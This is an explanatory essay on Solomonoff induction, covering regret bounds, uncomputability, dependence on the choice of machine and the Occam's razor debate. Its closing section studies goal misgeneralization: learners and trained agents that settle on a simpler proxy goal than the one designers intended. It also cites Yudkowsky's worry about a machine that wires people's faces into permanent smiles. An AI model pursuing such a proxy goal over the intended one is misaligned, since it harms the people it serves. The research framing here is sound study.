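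Past data reduce future error. Chernov and colleagues prove that, after l symbols x, the expected future error is at most (K(μ|x) + K(l)) × ln 2, plus a constant. This bound can be much tighter than the original one. Suppose every symbol in a sequence is the same random-looking picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel. The picture has a complexity of about 6.3 million bits, so the original bound allows millions of errors, although anyone who has seen the picture a few times expects it again. The newer bound limits the total error to a constant.

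The term K(l) remains even when the past contains everything needed to describe the source. In the example of zeros and ones, the length of the past specifies the rule, so K(μ|x) is nearly zero. But M's input was all zeros at every earlier step too, and nothing in it indicates that the run of zeros ends here.

### Random sequences on which convergence fails

Solomonoff's theorem guarantees that M's predictions converge with probability one, meaning that the sequences on which they fail to converge have a total probability of zero. But every individual sequence of endless coin flips also has probability zero, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence on any particular one of them.

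By Per Martin-Löf's standard definition, an individual sequence is random for a source if it passes every statistical test that a program could carry out, such as having the right long-run frequencies. Equivalently, M never gives the start of the sequence more than some fixed multiple of the probability that the source gives it. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a universal M and a sequence that is random for a fair coin, on which M's predictions do not settle at 1/2. They report that earlier proofs that M converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences, one in a textbook and one in a later paper, are wrong.

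This left open whether a better choice of M would avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf convergence of Solomonoff's mixture*, proved that it would not, because every universal mixture fails on some random sequence. The simpler of their two proofs uses the same sequence as Hutter and Muchnik, which depends on M itself. The nth symbol is 0 if M gives the string so far, extended by 0, a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and 1 otherwise. M then gives the first n symbols a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, which is the probability a fair coin gives them. If the nth symbol is 0, this follows directly from the rule. If it is 1, the extension by 0 has a probability of more than 2⁻ⁿ, which leaves less than 2⁻ⁿ for the extension by 1, since the string before it had at most 2^(−(n−1)).

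So the sequence is random by Martin-Löf's definition. But the mixture also contains a semimeasure that copies M along this sequence and gives no probability to a 1 wherever the rule selects a 0. Lattimore and Hutter show that this semimeasure's share of the weight never shrinks. At infinitely many steps, M's probabilities for 0 and 1 therefore add up to at most some fixed number below one, so they cannot both approach 1/2.

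*Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) shows that these failures, already known for fair coins, also occur for any computable source that always gives each symbol a probability between ε and 1 − ε, for some ε > 0. Saarinen considers this further evidence against treating Solomonoff induction as a gold standard. It seems to matter little in practice, because the sequences in these proofs are not computable and a coin has zero probability of producing one like them. Lattimore and Hutter also cite a proof by Miyabe that every universal semimeasure converges, for a fair coin, on all sequences that meet a stricter standard of randomness. Some predictors that are not universal converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence, but nobody knows how fast.

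### Black ravens

A predictor can also hold beliefs about general statements, such as "all ravens are black". Some older methods cannot learn these. Hutter applies Laplace's rule to a population of a million ravens, of which an observer has seen 1,000, all black. The rule gives a probability of about 0.1% that the rest are black, and for an infinite population the probability is always zero. M can do better because the program "every raven is black" has a positive weight from the start.

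Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, confirm that if a computable source never produces a non-black raven, M's belief that all ravens are black approaches certainty with probability one. But the remaining doubt shrinks more slowly than any computable rate, because short programs such as "black until raven number 10¹⁰⁰, then white" fit every observation before the change.

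The belief does not always rise on the way, either. According to Nicod's criterion, observing a black raven always supports the statement that all ravens are black. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine on which this is false at the first observation. Half of the prior weight goes to an endless series of things that are neither black nor ravens, a quarter to endless black ravens, just under a quarter to one black raven followed by endless non-black ravens, and the small remainder to all other programs. The statement "all ravens are black" starts with a probability of at least 75%. A black raven then eliminates the endless non-ravens, which made up most of that probability. If the remainder is 1%, the probability falls to 53% or less.

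That machine is contrived, but violations occur on every universal machine. Even if the observer sees nothing but black ravens forever, the probability M assigns to "all ravens are black" falls infinitely often. Some programs stop producing output, and they count in favour of the statement because they will never print a non-black raven. Each further observation eliminates the programs that stopped just before it, and sometimes this lowers the statement's probability more than the observation otherwise raises it. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the statement's probability falls only finitely often on any computable sequence in which every raven is black.

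Leike and Hutter blame Nicod's criterion, and an example from the statistician I. J. Good supports them by showing that the criterion also fails for ordinary Bayesian reasoning. In the example, one world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds, while another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so picking a black raven is evidence that a white raven exists. The endless violations are less informative, because they depend on counting stopped programs as support and disappear with rescaling.

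### Predicting well without the right hypothesis

The theorems cover statements about what an observer will see, such as "All ravens are black," but not statements about what produces the observations. Suppose one program computes the positions of the planets from orbits around the sun, and another computes the same positions from a complicated system of circles around the earth. No observation can distinguish the two programs, and M predicts equally well whichever has more weight. Hutter states that the aim is to predict the next symbol without first identifying a true model.

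Observations also can't distinguish between programs whose predictions differ only about situations that never arise. The convergence theorem compares M's predictions with the source's after the past that actually occurred, so it doesn't cover what M would predict after a different past.

Suppose a record lists patients' conditions, each followed by the treatment that a group of doctors chose. All the patients so far have been adults. Two rules match every choice but predict different treatments for children. If no child ever arrives, the odds between the rules stay where the prior put them, and M can satisfy every bound in this section while giving most of its weight to the wrong rule. Its prediction of what the doctors would do for a child may then be wrong, however long the record grows. If a child does arrive, M may assign the wrong treatment a probability near 1. The doctors' choice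 then eliminates the wrong rule, and the whole episode counts in the regret bound as the loss on a single symbol.

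## Can it be computed, and does the choice of machine matter?

No program can compute the predictions of Solomonoff induction. Programs can approximate them, but every approximation fails on some computable sequence that Solomonoff induction would learn. The predictions also depend on which universal machine we use to measure program length, and nobody has found a neutral way to choose one.

### Putnam's argument

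Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap gives a recipe for defeating any computable predictor. Take a program that reads the symbols so far and gives a probability that the next one is 0. Then build a sequence as follows:

1. Run the predictor on the sequence so far, which is empty at first.
2. If it gives 0 a probability of 1/2 or less, write a 0. Otherwise write a 1.
3. Go back to step 1.

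The predictor never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit on every symbol. Yet the sequence is computable, because the three steps are a program for it. Another predictor that ran this program would predict every symbol with no loss.

The recipe can be applied to Carnap's 1950 method, which uses Laplace's rule. Before any data, the method gives 0 a probability of 1/2, so the first symbol is 0. It then gives another 0 a probability of 2/3, so the second symbol is 1. After one of each, the probability of 0 is 1/2 again, so the third symbol is 0. After two 0s and one 1, the probability of 0 is 3/5, so the fourth symbol is 1. The result is 01010101..., the simplest pattern after a constant one, and the method fails to predict it.

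Adding the troublesome sequence to the predictor's list of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged predictor is also a program, and the same three steps produce a different sequence that defeats it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that the rival takes about as much time to run as the predictor it beats. Adding many such rivals to the list makes the predictor much slower and still leaves it open to unlimited regret.

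The recipe also limits what a short predictor can do. The program for the defeating sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions, so a predictor of 10,000 bits fails on some sequence whose complexity is barely above 10,000 bits. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* concludes more generally that a computable predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more, so no short, computable method can be nearly universal.

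Solomonoff induction does learn every computable sequence. By Putnam's argument, then, no program computes its predictions.

### Levin's way round it

The natural universal predictor would be a mixture of all computable probability measures. If a program could list those measures, it could also compute their mixture, and Putnam's recipe would then produce a computable sequence that the mixture fails to predict. So no program can list them.

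Levin solved this by enlarging the list. Sterkenburg compares the solution to a standard move in the theory of computation. Suppose a program could list every computable function that always returns an answer, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. The function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and always return an answer, so it would have to be on the list, but it differs from every function there. No such program can therefore exist. If the list also includes programs that sometimes run forever, g can appear on it, say at place 50, provided that program 50 never returns an answer on input 50. Levin did the same for probabilities by admitting machines that may stop producing output. A program can list the resulting semimeasures, and their mixture is one of them.

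The prior M(x) is lower semicomputable, which means a program that runs the machine on all inputs in parallel can approach it from below. An input that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x later, so the estimate may still rise at any point.

A prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both parts keep rising as the search finds more programs. If the search has found programs for x with a total weight of 0.04, of which 0.01 continues with a 1, the estimated probability of a 1 is 25%. If it then finds a program of weight 0.04 that continues with a 0, the estimate falls to 12.5%. If it next finds another program of weight 0.04 that continues with a 1, the estimate rises to about 42%.

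Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate M's predictions from below. Suppose a program could produce rising estimates that approach the probability M gives to the next bit being 1. Once an estimate passed 1/2, the true probability would have to be above 1/2. We could then compute the estimates for runs of 1s of every length in parallel until one passed 1/2. One eventually must, because "all 1s" is a computable sequence and M learns it. We write down that run and add a 0. Next we search for a further run of 1s after which an estimate again passes 1/2, which must exist because "this beginning, then all 1s" is also computable. We write that run down, add another 0, and repeat.

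The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, and M gives each of those 0s a probability below 1/2. But M's predictions converge to the correct symbols on every computable sequence, so the rising estimates cannot exist.

Sterkenburg credits Leike and Hutter with the first proof of this result. The predictions are only limit computable. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value, but the guesses may move away from it before then, and nothing shows when they have settled. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that rescaling the probabilities to add up to one leaves the predictions limit computable. Counting only the programs that produce output forever gives a prior that, on at least one universal machine, is not even limit computable.

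A forecaster who has to announce a probability by tomorrow must stop at one of the guesses. If the forecaster uses a rule to decide when to stop, the rule and the guesses together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If the forecaster has no such rule, they are not following a method. Sterkenburg concludes that being approximable in the limit does not make the ideal attainable.

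### What the approximations give up

The most direct approximation runs every program up to a fixed length for a fixed number of steps. With limits of 30 bits and a million steps, there are about two billion candidate programs and up to 2 × 10¹⁵ steps to run. Each extra bit of length doubles the work. The method misses every pattern whose programs are all too long or too slow, which under these limits includes any pattern that needs a program longer than 30 bits.

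Levin devised a search in the 1970s that needs no limits fixed in advance. It divides the running time among all programs, giving each n-bit program a share of 2⁻ⁿ. If a 20-bit program prints the data in 1,000 steps, the search finds it after about a billion steps in total. For a 40-bit program with the same running time, the search takes about 10¹⁵ steps. This kind of search is good at finding one short, fast program, but M's predictions come from the combined weight of all programs, including slow ones.

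Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 speed prior builds running time into the prior. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes the procedure behind it, FAST, which works in phases. Each phase doubles the available time and divides it among programs according to their length. Stopping after a fixed number of phases gives a usable predictor, but it isn't guaranteed to converge.

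In a simple version of the speed prior, a program of n bits that takes t steps has the weight 2⁻ⁿ/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding a bit does. A 20-bit program that needs a billion steps has about the same weight as a 40-bit program that needs a thousand. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) proves that a prior of this kind learns any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. Computing the prior itself can take doubly exponential time, which makes it impractical for all but the shortest sequences. In principle, the prior also gives up the guarantee of learning simple processes that take very long to simulate.

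Practical compression methods run quickly but give up far more. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which many file compressors use, replaces repeated stretches of data with references to earlier copies. Context tree weighting predicts each symbol from the few symbols before it. Both methods would treat the digits of π as random, although a short program prints them. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* adds that even methods designed as computable versions of Solomonoff induction, such as choosing the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description, need noticeably more data than the ideal.

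In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated random programs, ran them with a limit on length and time, and trained neural networks to predict each next symbol of the output under log loss. The Bayesian mixture of the programs has the lowest possible average loss on such data, so a perfectly trained network would make the same predictions as the mixture. Ebtekar and colleagues mention a 2026 extension by Cowsik and colleagues, in which the program generator evolves along with the network.

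No network trains perfectly, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) analyzes how the remaining error can affect predictions. Let η be the network's extra log loss over a whole sequence, averaged over sequences drawn from the mixture. The total squared error of the predictions, averaged over sources by prior weight, rises by at most 0.69 × η. For a single source of weight w, it can rise by on the order of η/w, which is about a million when η is 0.001 bits and w is 2⁻³⁰.

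The proof shows how a predictor can have a tiny average error but a large error on some sources. Suppose a predictor matches the mixture, except that after one particular beginning, which has probability 2⁻³⁰ under the mixture, it replaces the next million predictions with coin flips. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and only about one sequence in a billion begins this way, so the average loss rises by less than 0.001 bits. But on a source that always produces this beginning, the predictor does no better than chance for a million symbols. Li and Teng prove that for the universal mixture there are infinitely many sources on which the error can be this large.

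The suggested remedy is to decide which sources matter and train on them deliberately, which requires knowing in advance which ones matter. If a share λ of the training data comes from an important family of sources, the extra error on that family is at most of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was under the original prior. With λ at one tenth and η at 0.001, the second term is 0.01.

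### The invariance theorem and a machine with a shortcut

Program lengths depend on the machine that runs the programs. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The bound holds because V is universal and can run an interpreter for U. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, every program for U becomes a program for V that is 500 bits longer, so K_V(x) is at most K_U(x) + 500. The same argument works in the other direction with an interpreter for V, so c is the length of the longer interpreter. The priors of the two machines therefore differ by at most a fixed factor on every string, and the regret bounds change by at most a fixed number of bits.

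A small constant is enough to reverse a preference between hypotheses. On the toy machine from earlier, "alternate forever" had a code of 5 bits, and the switching rule, "alternate for eight symbols, then print only 1s", had a code of 12 bits. A second machine could print the switching rule's output if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise pass the rest of the input to the toy machine. On this machine, alternation takes 6 bits and the switching rule takes 1. The table shows how this changes the weights after the data 01010101.

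| | Toy machine | Machine with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/1,024 | 1/2,048 |
| Alternate forever | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Alternate for eight symbols, then 1s | 1/4,096 | about 1/2 |
| Probability that the next symbol is 1 | 2% | 97% |

The two machines make opposite predictions from the same data, although the second can run any program the first can with one extra bit added. If the ninth symbol is 0, the switching rule is ruled out, and from then on both machines give the same odds between the coin and alternation. But a designer could also build in a shortcut for a rule that switches after a million symbols, and that machine would favour the wrong rule for a million symbols.

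Sterkenburg points out that the theorem is reassuring if we fix two machines and let the data grow, because the constant divided by the number of symbols then goes to zero. But a person with a particular body of evidence has fixed data, and for fixed data we can choose two machines that make the difference in complexity as large as we like.

The constant matters more when the mixture is approximated. Li and Teng consider a network that approximates the mixture for one machine and is then given sources drawn from another machine's prior. Their bound on the average error contains the term 4ᶜ × η, where c is the constant in bits. Even when c is only 11, 4ᶜ is about four million.

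### Bad priors for an agent

A predictor with a bad prior gets corrected because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. The standard example of an agent built on the universal prior is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments, meaning programs that turn actions into observations and rewards. It weights them by the universal prior and takes the action with the highest expected future reward, with distant rewards counting for less.

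*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no analogue of the invariance theorem protects AIXI from a bad choice of machine. One of its constructions, the indifference prior, applies to an agent that counts only the rewards of its first m steps and has, say, two possible actions. The machine first reads m random bits, one for each step. Each bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment. Whatever the agent chooses, the environment receives each action with probability 1/2. Earlier swaps carry no information about later ones, so the agent can't learn to compensate. Every course of action therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

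Leike and Hutter consider that machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. Their dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss. It can be built around any computable policy, such as always taking the same action. It includes an environment that behaves just like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. They call this outcome hell. This environment gets a weight of 1/2, and the ordinary mixture gets a weight of 1/200. The total is still a universal mixture because every computable environment keeps some weight.

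While the agent obeys, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the odds between them stay at 100 to 1. If a value of 1 means the highest possible reward at every step, deviating has an expected value of at most 1/101, or just under 0.01. The agent therefore keeps obeying as long as it expects the policy to yield more than 0.01, and it never learns that hell does not exist.

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each it gets wrong, and the policy gets every third bit right. With this policy built into its prior, AIXI earns an average of 1/3, while random guessing would earn 1/2. The trap fails only if the agent cares about nothing beyond the next reward, because a threat about the future then doesn't affect its choices.

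The dogmatic machine also isn't very far from an ordinary one. When the threshold is 0.01, it can run the ordinary machine with an interpreter of only seven bits. For the ordinary machine to run the dogmatic one, the interpreter mainly has to describe the policy and the threshold, and both may be simple.

These results undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring intelligence by the reward an agent earns across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. But on a suitably chosen machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the machine. Extra exploration can help. BayesExp, an exploring agent designed by Tor Lattimore, approaches the best possible average performance on every machine, but to do so it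 must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### The search for a natural machine

Most people would say that the machine with the shortcut is cheating, but it is hard to turn this reaction into a rule. One proposal is to allow only machines that have a short interpreter on some reference machine, and perhaps to require a short interpreter in the other direction too. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

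In 2010, Markus Müller tried to remove the dependence on the choice of machine. He imagined a process that moves from machine to machine and is more likely to move to those that the current machine can simulate with a short interpreter. If the process settled into stable long-run proportions, those would be natural weights for the machines, and contrived machines that are hard to simulate would get little weight. But no stable proportions exist. Müller concluded, about this and similar approaches, that "There is no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence" (quoted in Sterkenburg 2016, *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam’s Razor*).

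For a long time Solomonoff regarded the dependence on a machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice. In later writings he accepted the choice as a way to include what one already knows. Sterkenburg compares this with Carnap, who began with a single favoured rule and by 1952 had a continuum of rules, from which the user selects one by choosing a number. On this view, the shortcut machine is a poor choice for anyone who has no reason to expect a switch after eight symbols, but it isn't defective. A prior that strongly favoured the switch would be a poor choice for the same reason.

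### Neth's dilemma

Supporters of Solomonoff induction usually answer the two complaints separately. They grant that the choice of machine is arbitrary, but point out that when the source is computable, all the universal priors converge with probability one to the true probabilities, and so to one another. Their answer to uncomputability is that we can approximate the predictions. The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that nobody can use both answers at once, and Sterkenburg takes up this point in the 2026 chapter.

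Suppose A and B are two computable approximations, perhaps based on different machines. Putnam's recipe yields a computable sequence on which A's probability for the correct next symbol never exceeds 1/2. B may have a program for this sequence among its hypotheses, in which case its probability for the correct next symbol approaches 1, and more data will not make their predictions agree. Supporters who keep the guarantee of convergence are therefore describing predictors that nobody can run, and if they recommend approximations instead, the initial choice of machine may matter forever.

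One response would be to permit only approximations that always converge with one another. All of them would then have to give zero probability to the sequence that defeats A, even though that sequence is computable. This is the kind of substantive assumption about the world that the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary. Another response would be to treat the universal prior as one's real belief and the approximation as a calculating aid. But the forecasts and decisions would still come from the aid, and two people with different aids may still disagree forever.

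The dilemma refutes the claim that a practical version of Solomonoff induction is free of arbitrary choices. It doesn't show that sensible approximations often disagree, since the sequence in the argument was constructed only to defeat A. How much they disagree on ordinary data is an empirical question, and Li and Teng's bound on the average error suggests that they may often disagree only a little.

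### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

In 2016, Sterkenburg objected to the argument that Solomonoff's theory justifies Occam's razor. According to that argument, Solomonoff's predictors favor short programs and provably converge to the truth on any computable source, so preferring simplicity leads to the truth. Sterkenburg used the result of Wood and colleagues that these predictors are exactly the Bayesian mixtures over all lower semicomputable hypotheses. In those terms, the argument is that a predictor built on the assumption that the source is computable will succeed if it is. Any Bayesian mixture that includes the true hypothesis succeeds in this sense, however it ranks its hypotheses.

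In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg attributes this success to dominance and cannot see what simplicity adds. Another theorem by Wood and colleagues, which Young summarises, fits this view. It shows that some semimeasures that are not the Solomonoff prior of any universal machine still dominate all the lower semicomputable ones, and so have the same guarantees.

Sterkenburg also doubts that the ideal can guide the design of learning methods. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a set of limits under which that predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, so the advice to approximate the ideal rules out no computable predictor. The remaining advice is to include as many hypotheses as possible, which hardly needs the mathematics. Adding a preference for simple hypotheses doesn't help, because every computable predictor favours short descriptions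 in some language. Sterkenburg thinks designers would do better to ask which assumptions their method makes and when those assumptions are appropriate.

Solomonoff called the theory a "gold standard" for induction, and Rathmanner and Hutter defended it as one in 2011. Ebtekar and colleagues give the most developed recent defence, and they begin by arguing that nobody can avoid some bias. Suppose a function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers from 0 to 18, and we know that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and exactly as many of them take 0 to 9 as take 0 to 0. Most people would guess that the function returns its input unchanged, but the data alone give no reason to. Past success with simple guesses doesn't give a reason either, because a series of learning problems is itself a learning problem, and many continuations of the series also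 fit what we have seen.

Ebtekar and colleagues then replace absolute simplicity with accessibility. Their predictor runs on a universal machine that can also consult a store of everything the learner already has, such as software, data sets and perhaps a copy of the web. They call this the learner's information vantage point. A program that has to spell out *Hamlet* is long, but one that can fetch the play from the store only has to include its address. If the learner has access to a more suitable machine, the store also contains an interpreter for it, which a short program can find and use.

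They prove a regret bound for this predictor, which holds on any data:

regret against a rival ≤ information in the rival's code about the data + a constant

The information term is the number of bits that the predictor would save on these data if it were given the rival's code. A rival whose code contains next year's football results can win by a wide margin, but nobody can write that program today. Adding a million random bits unrelated to the data gives a rival no advantage, although the older bound, which counts the length of the rival's code, would have allowed it a million bits. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create information about the data that wasn't there before. A rival can beat the predictor by much only if its code contains information about the data that the predictor has no access to.

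This is a better answer to the problem of the machine than an appeal to convergence. The learner's situation now fixes the store, so nobody can pick a machine afterwards to suit the result, and the shortcut machine from the table loses its appeal unless the learner has information that favours the switch. It also weakens Sterkenburg's complaint that anything counts as an approximation. The constant still depends on the underlying machine, though. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that one can choose that machine to keep the constants in their theorems small, which leaves the theorist some choice. The predictor also remains uncomputable, and they present it as the limit that methods approach with more computing power. As early evidence that real systems move towards this limit, they cite the networks trained on random programs and signs that ordinary networks lean towards simple functions.

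The two sides disagree less about Occam's razor than the titles of their papers suggest. Ebtekar and colleagues claim that no predictor within the learner's reach can do much better in total than one that favours short programs, not that the world is simple. Sterkenburg had already suggested in 2016 that the theory is most interesting when read as a claim about the best that predictors can do.

The new bound, like the old ones, covers only data that have arrived. When two rules agree on every example so far, the learner's prediction for a new kind of case still depends on which rule has the shorter programs, now measured given what the learner already has stored. A larger store can change which rule that is, because it may contain most of what the longer rule needs, though it may also contain most of what the shorter one needs.

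## What happens when the intended target is more complex than the simplest fit?

When the rule that designers want a machine to learn has a longer program than another rule that fits the same data, it starts with a lower probability. Only examples on which the two rules disagree can make up the difference. The rule the designers want is the intended target, and the shorter rule is a proxy. The complexity gap is the number of extra bits in the target's shortest program. Bayes' rule gives

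odds of proxy to target = 2^(complexity gap) × (probability of the data under the proxy ÷ probability of the data under the target)

In bits, the proxy's lead is the complexity gap minus the evidence for the target. (As before, this assumes that the two rules have similar numbers of equivalent programs.)

Suppose a care home wants a machine to judge whether its residents have had a good day. Staff provide records of past days and mark each one "good" or "bad". The intended target counts a day as good if the resident received good care. The proxy counts it as good if the resident made no complaint. If the target's program is 300 bits longer, equivalent to about 37 characters of plain text, the simplicity prior favours the proxy by 2³⁰⁰ to 1, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ to 1, before any data arrive.

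### When separating cases are rare

Suppose the rules disagree on one day in 1,000, for example because a resident was too heavily sedated to complain. Each rule allows for occasional errors and gives its own answer a probability of 1,023/1,024. When the rules disagree and the staff's mark matches the target, the target gains almost exactly ten bits. It needs 30 such cases to draw level, which takes about 30,000 records:

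examples needed = complexity gap ÷ (share of separating cases × bits per separating case)

Chance can move this point, usually to between 20,000 and 40,000 records. The change is abrupt. After 20 separating cases, the proxy is still ahead by 100 bits, or about 10³⁰ to 1. After the 29th, the odds are 1,000 to 1 for the proxy, and after the 31st, they are 1,000 to 1 for the target. Until the change, the machine makes the same kind of mistake about 30 times, almost always with near-total confidence, and nothing in its ordinary predictions shows that a change is coming.

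By the same formula, the target needs only about 300 records if designers make separating cases a hundred times more common. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of such cases with simulated mice that earn a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" worked nearly as well as "go to the cheese". With standard training, the mice kept going to the corner in new mazes unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10%, and a third task needed about 1%.

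Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried methods that repeatedly train the mouse on the mazes where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese does badly in exactly the mazes that separate the two goals, so training concentrates on those mazes. In the corner task, a 1% share of separating mazes was then enough for every version they tried. But the methods need a reliable reward in the separating mazes, and either some of those mazes to start from or a way to create them. In the task with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because its estimate of the best possible score was wrong.

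Unlike these mice, a Bayesian learner only takes longer to tell the intended target from the proxy when a smaller share of cases separates them. Practical training stops when the score is close enough to the maximum, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if separating cases are rare enough, an agent that always pursues the proxy already scores close enough.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a related result for a small neural network. The correct answer depends on whether two input bits differ, and a third bit matches the answer in almost every example. If the share of mismatches falls quickly enough as the inputs get longer, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third bit matches the answer and 0% where it doesn't. This happens even with enough data that the network would learn the correct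 rule if the third bit were uninformative. When the share of mismatches stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests the network eventually learns the correct rule but also retains the shortcut.

### When nothing separates the rules

If the residents who complained in the records are exactly those who received poor care, the two rules give every record the same probability, so the odds stay at 2³⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of the proxy however many records the machine sees. When it later judges a sedated resident's day, it follows the proxy.

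Testing the machine on unseen records doesn't help if they come from the same source as the training data. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates this with an old and possibly untrue story about a network that learned to find camouflaged tanks. It trained on 100 photographs and then classified another 100 perfectly, but in the army's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

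Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* is an early statement of the worry about learning values from examples. In 2001 Bill Hibbard had proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of caring more about dramatic effect than about truth. He also argued that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures would not fool it.

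Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from deciding which of them belongs in a category. Suppose a machine is trained on three smiles marked positive and some frowns, cats and boats marked negative. A rule that accepts only human smiles and a rule that also accepts molecular smiley faces both match every example, so the choice between them depends on how the machine generalises. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into two classes. Each new labelled image rules out half of the remaining divisions, so singling out one by elimination alone would take 2^65,536 examples.

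This answers Hibbard's point about skill. A more capable learner can represent both rules and easily tell a face from a molecule, but the examples still provide no evidence for one rule over the other. But the argument doesn't show that the unwanted rule has the shorter program. The number of rules that fit is irrelevant if nearly all of them are extremely long, and a learner with the right prior could pick the intended rule from three examples.

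Yudkowsky expects trouble because the boundaries of a category like "smile" depend on many of our values, including some that no example has yet involved. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece would not teach a machine whether switching off life support is murder, because nobody there was on life support. Yudkowsky separately objects that even a perfect concept of a human smile would be a bad goal, because a powerful machine could satisfy it by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles.

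In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett considers whether GPT-4's fairly good record of following directions and respecting moral constraints should change people's views of how hard the problem is. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including many discussions of cases that a set of labelled photographs would leave out. This writing can provide evidence that distinguishes the intended rule from a simpler one. It can also reduce the difference in complexity between the two rules for anything the model learns later.

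When the data leave the choice open, some practical networks behave much as the formula predicts. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes images that combine a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which is enough to predict the label. Networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. In another test, a network trained on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all fully predictive. Scrambling the simple feature reduced its accuracy to chance, but scrambling all the complex ones made no difference.

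### When the labels share the proxy's mistakes

The staff who mark the records may judge a day by whether anyone complained. If they do, each record on which the proxy and the intended target disagree adds ten bits to the proxy's lead. After 30,000 records, that lead has grown from 300 bits to about 600, and more records of the same kind increase it further.

If the staff's mark agrees with the proxy in a share q of the separating cases, the target gains an average of 10 × (1 − 2q) bits per case. When q is 5%, the target catches up with the proxy after about 33,000 records, compared with 30,000 when q is 0. At 30% it takes 75,000 records, and at 50% the target never catches up on average. Errors unrelated to the proxy usually only delay the target, because most of them fall on records where both rules are equally wrong.

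More data is therefore no substitute for correct labels on the cases that matter. Thirty sedated residents whose days an attentive doctor has marked would bring the target level. A million records from staff who go by complaints would put it another 10,000 bits behind. (A longer program that predicts the staff's verdicts, mistakes included, could also overtake both rules.)

### When the proxy comes with a list of exceptions

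So far each rule has allowed for occasional errors. If the rules instead make predictions with certainty, a single sedated resident whose day the staff mark as bad eliminates the complaint rule. But it doesn't eliminate the rule "no complaint means a good day, except in record 48,213". Twenty bits are enough to pick out one record from about a million, so this patched rule is 20 bits longer than the original and still 280 bits shorter than the target.

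Fifteen exceptions at 20 bits each use up the 300 bits, and a sixteenth makes the target about a million times more probable than the patched proxy. The exceptions must be distinct, because a thousand copies of the same record need only one entry in the list.

A single patch can also cover many counterexamples. Suppose the clause "except when the resident is sedated" takes 60 bits. It covers every sedated resident, so if all the counterexamples are of this kind, the target remains 240 bits longer than the patched rule, however many arrive. Four more kinds of counterexample, each needing its own 60-bit clause, would make the two equally long. Designers should therefore look for different kinds of counterexample, not just more of the same kind.

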